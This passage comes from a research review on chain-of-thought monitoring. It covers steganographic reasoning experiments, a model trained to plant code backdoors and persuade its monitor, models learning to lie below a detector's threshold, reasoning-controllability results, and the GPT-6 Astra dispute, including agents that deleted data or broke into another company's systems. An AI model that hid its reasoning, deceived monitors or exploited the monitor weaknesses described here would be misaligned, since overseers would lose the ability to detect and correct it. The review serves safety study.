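Schulz and colleagues suggest that the task is difficult because the model must do so much in one pass through the network. It must read back the last hidden state, work out the next one, encode it, and write a sensible piece of the visible answer. Messaging and encoded reasoning each require only some of these steps. This would explain why models learn the two simpler skills quickly and the combination slowly or not at all, but the experiments were not designed to test the explanation.

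### A cover that leaves room

It would also explain the one case where steganographic reasoning was easy. The visible task in that case was a packing problem, in which the model tries many combinations of items and reports the best. The choice of combinations to try is supposed to be arbitrary, so the model can hide information in that choice without making the answer worse.

With this cover and a reward for each correct state, the 35-billion-parameter model went from chance to 100% accuracy in about 20 training steps, or roughly 1,300 attempts. Its text also became less suspicious over training, with the average suspicion score falling from 3.3 to 1.2. GPT-5.5 was the only one of nine models to manage this from instructions and examples alone. It gave the right final state after 24 steps 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer directly.

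That comparison is good evidence that GPT-5.5 was computing through the text. For the trained models, Schulz and colleagues changed one hidden state partway through an answer and let the model continue. If the model had been working silently and only copying out results, the later states should have been unaffected. In the two packing runs, 84% and 71% of the later states followed the error. Some models trained on the other covers also carried the error forward and others lost track, but after the first three or four states none of them recovered the true sequence. The failed runs also got only about that far, so three or four steps may be roughly the most these models can do silently on such tasks.

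Rewarding every hidden state is unrealistic, since no developer would check the steps of a computation they didn't know about. Schulz and colleagues therefore repeated the packing experiment and rewarded only the final state, still with the suspicion discount. The 35-billion-parameter model stayed at chance for all 40 training steps. A Qwen model with 397 billion parameters reached 100% accuracy by step 30, after fewer than 2,000 attempts. The intermediate states in its answers also became fully accurate, although the training didn't reward them.

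Two features of this run made success easier. The prompt supplied the encoding, so the model only had to learn that using it helped. The discount for suspicion was also mild, with c = 0.5, so even the worst score removed only half of the accuracy reward. The larger model's average suspicion score was 5.2, at which a correct answer still kept about 77% of that reward. Elsewhere, the researchers count an answer as covert only if it scores 3 or less. The larger model had learned to compute in the text but, by that standard, not yet to hide it well, though its suspicion score was still falling when training stopped.

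### Training against two monitors

Schulz and colleagues used artificial side tasks. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models* described an attempt to train the same kind of skill in the model's reasoning, in a setting closer to real misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to solve a programming problem correctly and also plant a backdoor, a flaw that makes the program give a wrong result on a particular input. Reasoning was useful because a good backdoor takes planning. The monitors were prompted versions of Sonnet 3.5, set so that they wrongly flagged 1% of honest solutions.

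The researchers first fine-tuned the model on examples of reasoning that they had rewritten to be subtle, keeping only those the monitors missed. They then used reinforcement learning to train three versions against different monitors. For each version, they measured how often the backdoor worked and went unnoticed, counting only programs that were otherwise correct. They also measured whether this rate rose when the model could reason for longer.

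One version faced a monitor that saw only the finished code. It discussed its backdoors openly in its reasoning, and they succeeded more often with nearly every doubling of the reasoning length. Another version faced a monitor that read both the reasoning and the code. It learned to plant blatant backdoors and persuade the monitor, in its reasoning, that they were harmless. A monitor that saw only the code still caught these backdoors. The last version faced both monitors and failed if either flagged its code, and longer reasoning did not help it.

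Persuasion differs from the three kinds of hidden text because the evidence is in plain view and the monitor misjudges it, much as the language-model judges did in the study by Wong and colleagues. A model that relies on persuasion has therefore not learned to plan in disguise. Being open to persuasion is still a practical weakness in a monitor, but a second monitor that never sees the reasoning seems to be a good defence.

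Anthropic suggests that the version facing both monitors may have made no progress because partly disguised reasoning works less well for the model and is still caught just as often, so training doesn't reward the first steps towards a disguise. Omission has no such barrier, so training against a monitor could quickly teach a model to leave reasoning out and still fail to produce hidden computation.

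A side experiment by the same team supports the same conclusion. The team rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for solving mathematics problems with reasoning that a classifier could not recognise as mathematics or ordinary English. The text did not have to look innocent, which should have made the task easier. The model never learned reasoning that was both illegible and useful in up to 4 million attempts, though it learned to fool a weaker classifier. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the model was small and the experiment lacked proper baselines.

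It does help explain why encoded reasoning looked so easy in the other two studies. The coin has two sides, and the side tasks used by Schulz and colleagues have between two and five states, so a few substitutes are enough. Ordinary mathematical reasoning would need a code for a large part of the language. Anthropic also cites work by Stickland and colleagues (2025), in which the performance of models fine-tuned to reason in a cipher fell from 66.6% to 37.6% on honest tasks. A misaligned model planning something complicated would face a problem more like these than like encoding the result of a coin flip.

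The main experiment covered only one kind of misbehaviour in short programs, with a single attacking model that is old by 2026 standards. The experiment's training also used several orders of magnitude less computing power than a lab uses for a production model. Anthropic says explicitly that the result does not justify putting reasoning monitors into the reward in production. The result does support the claim that subtle reasoning was unlikely to appear in models of that generation without deliberate training for it.

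### Why production models have not shown it

Schulz and colleagues write that nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model, and list three possible explanations. Current training may put little direct pressure on models to hide things in their chain of thought. Models may have too little control over what they write there. Or the skill may be hard to learn even when training rewards it.

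These would protect developers in different ways. Little pressure protects a laboratory only until it puts a reasoning monitor into the reward. Little control might still protect it after that, depending on the model. OpenAI found that larger models control their chains of thought better, while longer reasoning and additional post-training make control worse. If the skill itself is hard, developers keep some protection even after making the mistake of training against a monitor.

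The experiments were designed to remove the first two protections. Schulz and colleagues applied pressure and avoided the question of control by using the model's output rather than its reasoning, but reinforcement learning still failed on ordinary covers. Anthropic applied pressure to the reasoning of Sonnet 3.7, which had shown unusually high control over its chain of thought in tests by Chen and colleagues, and the training failed there too. Both results suggest that difficulty is a separate protection, at least for the models and amounts of training involved. They don't show that difficulty alone would be enough in a production run.

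### How far the reassurance survives scale

Schulz and colleagues call their findings reassuring for chain-of-thought monitoring. That seems fair for current models, but it is harder to say how long it will stay true. They report that in both the prompting and the reinforcement learning experiments, successes on the packing problem tended to come from more capable models, and that they could not afford to run their strongest methods on frontier systems.

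The smaller Qwen model was able to do the computation, since it learned the packing version when every hidden state earned reward. When only the final answer earned reward, it never discovered that doing the computation would earn it, while the larger model did. Scale therefore seems to have helped with discovery rather than ability, and discovery was also the bottleneck in the coin experiment. However, there was only one run of each model, and the two come from different generations of the Qwen family, so size may not be the whole reason for the difference.

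The obstacle seems to be different on ordinary text. The smaller model failed there even with a reward for every state, apparently because it could not hide and compute at the same time. Nobody has reported a reinforcement learning run that tests whether a 397-billion-parameter model or a frontier model can learn to do both. GPT-5.5 did not do both when prompted, but prompting is the weakest of the three methods.

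The study's largest model, Inkling, with 975 billion parameters, failed to learn steganographic reasoning under supervised training. Schulz and colleagues read this as a sign that the difficulty persists at scale, but the run was too short to be much evidence either way. They stopped it at twice the number of steps Inkling had needed for messaging. On the same kinds of cover, every model that succeeded needed at least 2.4 times as many steps for reasoning as for messaging.

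Although the packing problem is unusual, Schulz and colleagues note that the transcripts of AI agents are full of repetitive choices that could go one way or another without affecting the work. They recommend that monitors pay particular attention to these choices. It is unknown whether real transcripts offer as much room for hidden computation as the packing problem.

The reassurance is therefore strongest for models like those already tested, reasoning in ordinary prose, and it weakens as models get better at discovering what a sparse reward favours. A laboratory that wanted to rely on it would have to repeat the training experiments on each new model and run them for a long time. One model in this study made almost no progress for more than 9,000 steps, then learned the skill in under 1,000.

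## When does training against a monitor produce honesty instead?

Training against a monitor sometimes makes a model behave better. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, a large enough penalty cut hacks to a few percent of passing solutions. The outcome depends mainly on how much misbehaviour the monitor catches, how large the penalty is, how close training keeps the model to its starting version, and whether the model can earn the reward honestly.

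### Rewarding corrections

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a fairly clear success. The researchers trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model, to make fewer false claims. When a probe flagged a claim as probably false, the model had to maintain, retract or correct it. Other probes scored the retractions and corrections, and those scores went into the reward.

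The study reports a 58% reduction in false claims, but most of that comes from running the probes while the model writes and putting the corrections into its text. With no probes running, the trained model made 10% fewer false claims, and only this smaller reduction is evidence that training changed the model's own behavior.

The improvement seems real. A separate grader with web search counted the false claims, and the model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it had not simply become vaguer. The reward probes also worked equally well on the activations of the trained and original models.

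Prasad and colleagues ran the probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which read the trained model's text, so the trained model could not raise its score by changing its own internal representations. They conclude that correcting claims was easier to learn than evading the probes, and add that this might change with more training. It probably also helped that false claims earned no reward, so the model lost nothing by dropping them, whereas a model that hacks a coding test would lose reward by stopping.

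### How much the detector has to catch

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a harder case, where an undetected lie earns more reward than the truth. In preference learning, a model learns from pairs of answers labelled to show which is better. Cundy and Gleave imagined a company with many cheap labellers, who prefer a deceptive answer unless something alerts them to the deception, and a few expensive ones, who prefer the truth.

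Researchers built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful answer and one that contradicted facts given earlier. They trained a lie detector on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 5% of the data, and used it to help label the rest. A truthful answer scored 1, a lie that the detector caught scored −1, and a lie that it missed scored 2. An expensive labeller reviewed everything the detector flagged, so false alarms didn't lower the scores of truthful answers.

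If the detector catches a share t of lies, a lie earns an average reward of 2 − 3t. Telling the truth earns more whenever t is above one third, and nearly every detector in the study caught a larger share than that. So if the detectors had kept catching lies at their original rate, training should have produced honesty in almost every case.

It did not. The table covers three of the trained models, each tested on the same 100 prompts. GRPO is the group-comparison method that Zhou and Tao also used. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains only on the fixed pairs.

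| Training method | Lies the detector catches | Average reward for a lie, at that rate | Lies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | −0.85 | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 0.29 | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | −0.46 | 15% |

The averages are misleading because the detector's catch rate, t, does not stay fixed. The model trained with the 57% detector learned to tell lies that nearly always scored below the detector's threshold. With GRPO, the change was abrupt, and models lied in the great majority of their answers when the catch rate was below roughly 70%.

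A better detector leaves fewer examples of missed lies in the training data. These examples matter because GRPO scored new answers with a separate reward model trained on the detector's labels. When Cundy and Gleave trained that reward model on the exact reward values instead of noisy comparisons, the detector had to be more accurate for the trained model to become honest. Larger models may learn more from the same few examples, which would also increase the accuracy required. But detectors improved slightly with model size, and the experiments with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend with size.

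DPO kept deception below 25% with realistic detectors. It doesn't score the model's own answers during training, so the model has little opportunity to find lies that the detector misses. But the original Llama model already lied 22% of the time on this dataset. DPO seems mostly to have stopped the labels from making the model more deceptive, while GRPO with a good detector made it less deceptive.

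False alarms can undo some of the benefit. In a cheaper variant, Cundy and Gleave penalised every flagged answer without review, including truthful ones. In preliminary results, models became more honest as the detector caught more lies, but lying rose again once it caught over 90% of them, where false alarms were also more common. The evidence for this rise is thin because one model trained with a 95% detection rate lied far more than expected.

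### Staying close to an honest model

The KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting version, affects the result in a different way. A coefficient β sets its strength. If training finds the best possible trade-off between reward and closeness, the probability of an answer y is proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

where π₀(y) is its probability under the starting model and R(y) is its reward. A small β lets differences in reward dominate, and a large β keeps the model near where it began.

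Suppose a concealed hack earns 1 more unit of reward than an honest answer. The table shows how often the trained model would choose the hack over the honest answer, for two starting frequencies. The numbers are invented.

| β | Reward multiplies the odds by | Hack starts at 1 per 1,000 honest answers | Hack starts at 1 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 96% | 2.2% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 13% | 0.015% |
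| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.7% | 0.0007% |

A value of β that fails to suppress a form of concealment that is fairly common in the starting model can still suppress a rare one. A KL penalty therefore helps keep a model as bad at evasion as it was at the start, but it would equally preserve dishonesty in a model that started out dishonest. Real training only approximates this formula, and values of β do not transfer directly from one experiment to another.

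In Cundy and Gleave's experiments with a detector that caught about 68% of lies, GRPO models trained with β below 0.05 lied undetected about 90% of the time. As β rose, deception fell towards zero. With a detector that caught about 91% of lies, β mattered much less. Cundy and Gleave doubt that a high β is a practical protection for the most advanced models, because developers of reasoning models use ever smaller values.

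In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque and colleagues varied the KL penalty and the monitor's penalty across a grid of settings to map their combined effect. They trained models in the programming environment that Zhou and Tao later adapted, using a probe for deception as the monitor. Zhou and Tao report that some settings produced obfuscation and others produced honest models, which appeared where both penalties were high enough.

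It makes sense that honesty would need both a large enough monitor penalty and a large enough KL penalty. If the monitor penalty is too small, the model still gains reward from hacks that the probe detects, and a weak KL penalty lets it move far from the original model to find a hack that the probe misses. Zhou and Tao trained all their models with a weak KL penalty (a coefficient of 0.0001), so their failures are little evidence of what a stronger one would do.

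A model can evade a probe by changing what it writes or by changing the activations that go with the same text. To tell these apart, Wong and colleagues run the probe on the finished text twice, once with the trained model's activations and once with the original model's. They call the difference representation drift, a measure they took from the Atlas. They find drift even when the probe affects only the reward, which they write is contrary to the Atlas. The disagreement matters because, without their finding, keeping the probe out of the loss would look like a simple way to protect it.

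### How hard to press

A heavier penalty discourages open hacking but also gives the model more to gain from fooling the monitor. Wong and colleagues measured how large the monitor's penalty was relative to the rest of the reward early in training, before hacking began. When the relative penalty was larger, fewer runs ended in hacking (a correlation of −0.65). With probes, a larger relative penalty also correlated weakly with more representation drift.

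The heaviest penalty failed in another way. When the penalty rose in proportion to the probe's score and had twice the weight of the reward for correct code, 40% of runs ended with models that gave only incorrect answers. Training had taught these models to keep the probe's score low instead of solving the task. Counting only hacks could have made these runs look successful.

Developers can drop flagged attempts from training instead of penalising them. When the monitor was a probe, this completely prevented representation drift, probably because the model no longer learned from flagged attempts. Some models still hacked by writing solutions that the probe already failed to flag. Dropping attempts gave no benefit when the monitor was a language model.

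### An honest answer within reach

In the earlier worked example, easier problems made honesty more competitive. Comparing only the best honest answer with the best dishonest one can be misleading, as Wong and colleagues' medical environment shows. The model answered patients' questions, each followed by a leading question that suggested a diagnosis. Half of the suggestions were right. The model received a reward of 1 for agreeing with the reference physician and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient who was wrong.

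The model learned to agree with patients even though a correct answer always earned at least as much as a sycophantic one. This was probably because it knew far too little medicine for honesty to be the better strategy. A model that always agreed would earn 1 on half of the questions and 0.5 on the other half, an average of 0.75. On the standard training questions, the model initially matched the physician only about 25% of the time.

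The ordinary probe penalty did not reduce this sycophancy. Wong and colleagues then lowered the threshold for flagging an attempt, replaced hard questions with easier ones, and dropped flagged attempts from training instead of penalizing them. Sycophancy fell by 22.4%, to about the rate in a model trained without the loophole. When the monitor was a language model, they kept the penalty but used a more capable model as the judge, and got a similar result with no loss of medical accuracy.

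They made the same kinds of change in an environment that rewarded detailed biographies, where the model had learned to invent facts. The improved judge reduced the invention by 86.2%, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9%. The probe had caught 68% of cases in the data used to prepare it, but only about 30% of those that appeared in training. Easier biographies slightly hurt the probe, so easier problems don't always help.

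### Aligned, orthogonal and in conflict

*Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict* (Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to think about these cases before training begins. According to Zhou and Tao, it sets out when a reward on the chain of thought is aligned with the reward for the outcome, orthogonal to it, or in conflict with it.

If a model has to add up a long list of numbers, a reward for writing each running total clearly is aligned with the task, because the totals also help the model reach the right sum. Its reasoning should therefore stay readable. A reward for writing in lower case is orthogonal to the task, because it doesn't affect how hard the sum is, and it should change little about what a monitor can learn.

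When a coding model can pass a test by hard-coding the answer, a penalty for mentioning the shortcut conflicts with the task reward, which reinforces using it. The model can earn the reward and avoid the penalty by using the shortcut without mentioning it. According to Zhou and Tao, Kaufmann and colleagues found on the MBPP programming exercises that such conflicting rewards can preserve the unwanted behaviour while suppressing discussion of it. The experiment by Baker and colleagues fits the same description.

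Whether a penalty is orthogonal depends on whether the model needs what the penalty removes, and a developer may not know that without testing. Skaf and colleagues penalised the use of certain characters' names. A name has nothing to do with misbehaviour, but the penalty was not orthogonal because the model needed some way to refer to the characters.

The classification concerns written reasoning, but it extends naturally to lie detectors. Cundy and Gleave's rewards were in conflict at every setting, since an undetected lie always earned more than the truth, yet the share of lies ranged from 8% to 93%. The classification is good at identifying where a model has an incentive to conceal, but whether the model acts on that incentive depends on the detector, the KL penalty and how the model explores. The success with factual corrections also fits the classification, because there the reward gave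 the model no reason to keep making false claims.

A conflict can also weaken as a model improves, because a shortcut adds little once honest attempts nearly always pass. Training against the same monitor could therefore be risky early on and fairly safe later.

### Knowing which case applies

Developers can measure or set some of these conditions before training, which gives them some evidence about whether a run will produce honesty or evasion. They can estimate how often honest attempts succeed, choose the KL penalty, and count the monitor's false alarms on work known to be honest.

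The detector's catch rate is the hard one, because the detector has to catch misbehaviour that training has yet to produce. The biography probe's fall from 68% to about 30% illustrates the problem. Wong and colleagues tried to solve it by fitting a probe to hacks from earlier, unmonitored runs. This probe suppressed hacking both when they repeated those runs and when they used new random seeds. With new seeds, though, the model's representations drifted as much as they had with the ordinary probe. The probe was becoming less reliable even while the model behaved well, so training may still have rewarded evasion.

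The objection is therefore right about prediction, and Zhou and Tao's runs show that the random seed alone can change the result. Pilot runs can still show which outcomes are possible, especially if developers repeat them with several seeds. During the main run, developers can label a fresh sample of the model's work and check how much misbehaviour the detector now catches. To do this, they need a way to recognise misbehaviour without the detector, such as tests the model never sees or careful human review.

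The monitor's scores are a poor substitute for checking whether answers are true. In Cundy and Gleave's study, most answers from the model that lied 93% of the time scored under the threshold, but many scored well above typical truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught many of these lies. However, the DPO model also had raised scores, and 85% of its answers were true. Developers can treat unusual scores as a reason to look more closely, but they still have to check the answers.

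## Do models stay poor at controlling their reasoning when nothing rewards it?

If evasion stays weak until training rewards it, a model never trained against a reasoning monitor should remain poor at controlling its chain of thought. Nearly all the models OpenAI tested up to March 2026 fitted this prediction, but its later models fit it less well. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can often control its reasoning when asked, even though OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on that reasoning during training.

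### The low scores of March 2026

CoT-Control, the test behind OpenAI's March findings, pairs problems from established benchmarks with instructions about the model's reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes one task in which the model has to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its chain of thought.

Most of the 13 models followed the instructions in fewer than 10% of their chains of thought, and DeepSeek R1 had the lowest score, 0.1%. The highest was probably 36.1%, which The Decoder reports for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shivam, in *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, gives the highest as about 15.4%, although his list of tested models also includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet. His figure probably covers only current models, because OpenAI gives 15.4% as the maximum for any "current frontier model" and the test included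 two successors to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The models scored much higher, between 37.8% and 69.3%, when the instructions applied to their outputs. They also seemed to understand what the instructions required of their reasoning. GPT-5.2, which was told to avoid the word "XOR", wrote in its chain of thought that it had already used the word, and then used it four more times.

This gap fits the thesis, because companies train models to follow instructions in their answers, while ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't reward them for doing so in their reasoning. But the gap also means that the models already had much of the skill and would only have to extend it from their answers to their reasoning.

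Longer chains of thought are harder to control partly because they offer more chances to slip. If a model followed an instruction in 97% of its sentences, its slips were independent, and a single slip counted as a failure, it would control 74% of chains with 10 sentences, 22% of those with 50, and 5% of those with 100.

Reinforcement learning also lowered the controllability score of OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, a small open model. OpenAI tracked the score as the model trained on math problems whose answers a program could check, and found that it fell by more than a factor of ten. Reinforcement learning often makes chains of thought longer, which may account for some of the fall.

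Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised scores by at most four percentage points. An automated search for better prompts raised scores on the instructions used in the search, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction. At the time, the training that made models better at reasoning seemed to make them worse at disguising it, and prompting could not easily reverse that.

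### The rise to GPT-6 Astra

Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported much higher scores. The table covers only chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, so differences in length don't distort the comparison much. The last column, which is not from OpenAI, uses the simple model above, with 50 sentences per chain, to estimate how often each model would have to slip to get its score.

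| Model | Chains of thought controlled | Implied slips per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 3.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | 1.0% |

On these assumptions, slips had already halved between GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the trend began before Astra. A fairly steady fall in slips can also look like a sudden jump in the score, because a single slip makes the whole chain count as a failure. Under the same assumptions, Astra would still control only about 8% of chains five times as long.

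The increase appears in all three sets of questions that OpenAI used and for all eight types of instruction. In its own test, the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra followed the instruction in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. The table leaves out these percentages because they come from a different test. The Institute also found that Astra's control declined considerably over longer stretches of reasoning.

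GPT-5.4 Thinking doesn't belong in the series either. The Decoder reports that the model controlled 0.3% of its chains of thought when they were 10,000 characters long, or roughly 2,500 tokens of English. Longer chains are harder to control, so comparing that figure with Astra's 60.9% would exaggerate the rise.

Two examples in the system card show how much this skill varies. In one, the models had to solve a physics problem about decaying particles while alternating between upper and lower case. GPT-5.5 Thinking spent much of its reasoning on whether to comply and then broke the rule. Sol wrote mostly symbols instead of sentences, but still didn't follow the instruction. Astra followed it from the start and wrote out a complete, correct calculation, which a monitor could still read despite the odd capitals.

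In the other example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question, which asked which official had a certain nickname. Astra described a quiet room and still gave the right answer. This text would be useless to a monitor, but the question required recall rather than a chain of steps, and Astra could probably answer it in a single pass. The example therefore shows that Astra could control the text and answer without relying on it, but it is not evidence of steganographic reasoning.

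OpenAI was still investigating the cause when it published the card. It found that Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, unlike that of earlier models, and that the rise was correlated with an increase in the model's capability without a chain of thought. OpenAI was fairly confident that it had not directly graded the chain of thought to any significant extent, and quite confident that changes in architecture did not explain the difference in controllability.

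That correlation has a plausible explanation. If a model can do most of a task without writing out its reasoning, it doesn't need the text for computation and can make it follow almost any instruction. Models should then have the least control over their reasoning on tasks they can't do without writing it out. The decline in control over longer reasoning fits this explanation, but it could also occur because longer reasoning gives a model more chances to break the instruction.

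Astra is thus a serious but not decisive counterexample to the claim that models control their reasoning poorly by default. OpenAI's statement does not rule out small amounts of direct grading of the reasoning, or indirect influences. For example, rewards that judge only the output might also change the reasoning, and a model might pick up habits from text that other models wrote.

### Doing more without writing

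The change in no-CoT capability is at least as large. The UK AI Security Institute measured it with mathematics competition problems that the models had to answer without writing reasoning. It reported each model's time horizon, which is how long people need to solve problems that the model gets right 50% of the time. Astra's horizon was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol.

The Institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. Competition mathematics may also differ from the misbehaviour that developers worry about. But OpenAI saw the same trend in its own tests, including tasks that required an immediate numerical answer, which left the model nowhere else to write its working. Models can therefore probably misbehave in more ways than before without leaving a trace in the chain of thought.

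No reward for concealment is needed to produce this kind of improvement. Before reinforcement learning, developers pretrain a model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. They track its progress with perplexity, which measures how badly the text surprises the model. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one eighth would have a perplexity of 8. Lower is better, and reducing perplexity is the purpose of pretraining.

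The blog post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that a pretrained model's perplexity strongly predicts how capable the finished model is without chain of thought. The two may be connected because pretraining on text that states results without the working directly rewards silent computation. For example, if the text contains "17 × 24 = 408", the model has to work out at least roughly what the product is before it writes any of the answer in order to give the 4 a high probability.

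This correlation does not prove that lower perplexity is the cause, since models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and newer. But if draganover is right, a laboratory can avoid using monitors in its rewards and still lose some of the protection that comes from a model's need to write out its reasoning. Draganover asks all frontier laboratories to publish how their models' no-CoT time horizons vary with perplexity, as OpenAI has done. Outsiders could then at least predict how much reasoning the next model will be able to do without writing it out.

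### What each stage of training contributes

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026), OpenAI reports that lower perplexity after pretraining and some changes in architecture improved models' ability to reason without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could both increase models' ability to control their chains of thought. OpenAI concludes that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as companies scale towards more intelligent systems.

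The finding about reinforcement learning seems to contradict the March result, in which the same kind of training cut a model's controllability by more than a factor of ten. But the March result came from one small model trained only on mathematics. Its reward depended on the final answer, so training did not favor keeping or improving its ability to follow instructions about style.

Reinforcement learning for a frontier model covers many more kinds of task than it does for a small mathematics model, and some of them reward following detailed instructions in the output. A capable model might learn a general habit of following instructions and apply it to its reasoning too. Getting better at solving problems without a chain of thought could have the same effect, because the wording of the reasoning would matter less. Both explanations are conjectures, but either would allow reinforcement learning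 to lower control in the small mathematics model and raise it in Astra.

The two results are compatible, because OpenAI claims only that reinforcement learning can increase controllability. But people can no longer reassure themselves, as they could in March, that more reinforcement learning will keep models weak at controlling what they write. Whether it raises or lowers controllability seems to depend on the model and on what the training rewards.

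The study also strengthens the case for the rival view that evasion grows with general capability. Its evidence is strongest for no-CoT capability, which improves as models get better at predicting text, an aim of pretraining that developers could hardly give up. The evidence is weaker for controllability, because reinforcement learning and model-generated data are broad categories. Either could contain an unnoticed reward or example that favours control, which a developer could in principle find and remove.

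### Control and escape from detection

Controllability is only a proxy for evasion, because to escape a monitor, a model must also judge what would look suspicious and either manage without writing it down or describe it in a way the monitor accepts. Inc. Russia, a business news site, reports that in some of the tests in OpenAI's November study, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past monitoring. In its own summary, OpenAI is less specific and describes controllability and no-CoT capability as imperfect proxies for monitorability. The reported result is plausible, but a news summary is weak evidence for it. Astra improved both at controlling its reasoning and at evading monitors. When OpenAI told models about a monitor or asked them to avoid one, Astra escaped detection more often than Sol in several tests, though it apparently could not hide reasoning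 that it needed to complete a task.

OpenAI also measured Astra's monitorability without asking it to hide anything. A second model, the monitor, read Astra's chain of thought and answered a question about Astra's behaviour, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. The score is the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor recognised, multiplied by the share of cases without it that the monitor cleared. A monitor that recognised 90% and cleared 80% would score 0.72, while one that flagged every case would score zero.

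Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths of reasoning. OpenAI says this was mostly because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought that left out or weakened the evidence, and sometimes wrote almost nothing. In three of the test environments, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length. This suggests that Astra was omitting its reasoning more than disguising it. OpenAI attributes the pattern to Astra being less likely to put its reasoning into words and having less need to.

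The gap remained in two environments even at longer lengths. In one, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, but the justification in its reasoning looked independent of that opinion. Bürger and colleagues similarly found that a patient's sex could influence a diagnosis without appearing in the reasoning. Neither result establishes that the model was trying to conceal anything.

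Monitors that saw only Astra's actions and outputs did better than they had with Sol. Some of this was a real improvement, because Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. In other environments, OpenAI attributed the higher scores to problems with how the monitor had judged Sol. When the monitor could see everything, Astra was still generally harder to monitor than Sol.

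If brevity causes much of the loss, longer reasoning could recover part of it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* had already found that models were easier to monitor when their chains of thought were longer. Inc. Russia reports that, in OpenAI's earlier research, a smaller model with long reasoning could sometimes match a stronger model with short reasoning, and was easier to monitor. But the smaller model needed more computing power, which a company serving millions of requests has good reason to avoid. Commercial pressure can therefore make models harder to monitor even if nobody wants to hide their reasoning.

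### The dispute over Astra's visible reasoning

The argument about Astra began before its release, when *The Information* reported on 1 September 2026 that OpenAI had built it with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). draganover describes the reported design as a looped transformer, which sends each token through some of the same layers several times, giving the model more steps of computation before it has to write anything.

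In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Marcus (2026), in *Red Alert*, objected that OpenAI was making monitoring harder just after an incident that better monitoring might have prevented. He agreed with Korbak and colleagues that monitoring the chain of thought is imperfect but worth preserving.

Greenblatt and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, are on opposite sides of the argument, but both co-wrote that 2025 paper with Korbak and colleagues. It recommended that developers consider how their decisions would affect monitorability. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that Pachocki has also warned against a race into unmonitorability. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether readable reasoning is valuable than about how much of it a company may give up and what it must offer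 in return.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists Astra's lower monitorability among the most important facts about the release and calls preserving monitorability a core goal of the company's research. OpenAI argues that the worrying results came largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. It regards a model's alignment as the main protection in a large public release and monitoring as an additional layer.

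OpenAI's best evidence that Astra is better aligned than Sol comes from replaying 54,218 internal coding tasks with simulated tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. But a monitor raised these flags, and OpenAI's production monitor reads the models' reasoning as well as their actions. A model that reveals less in its reasoning could receive fewer flags without behaving any better. This probably doesn't explain most of the difference, because serious cases included acts such as deleting data without permission, which a monitor can see in the actions.

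Evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it may be in a test, complicates the comparison. It appeared in 9.6% of Astra's attempts at these tasks and 2.8% of Sol's. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed it, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But OpenAI could exclude only the awareness that a model writes down, and Astra writes down less. Apollo Research, which tested Astra separately for deception and sabotage, found high rates of evaluation awareness and had only three days for its tests. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

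The critics' claim about architecture is also only partly settled. OpenAI's confidence that architecture was not responsible applies to controllability, but Greenblatt and others were worried about reasoning that never appears in the text. Two months later, OpenAI reported that some architectural changes do improve no-CoT reasoning. This makes the concern reasonable, but it doesn't show how much of Astra's improvement came from its design and how much from better pretraining.

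In September, OpenAI said it would not accept a further loss of monitorability beyond a certain limit without new ways to demonstrate alignment. Within months, it released its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, and argues that the company seems to have no plan to fix this. OpenAI had listed several lines of research in September, including activation monitoring and training that encourages readable reasoning without rewarding obfuscation. But the GPT-6 Astra card gave no figure for the limit, so outsiders cannot use the commitment to judge whether GPT-6.2 Astra exceeded it.

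## Can concealment be learned when no monitor reads the reasoning?

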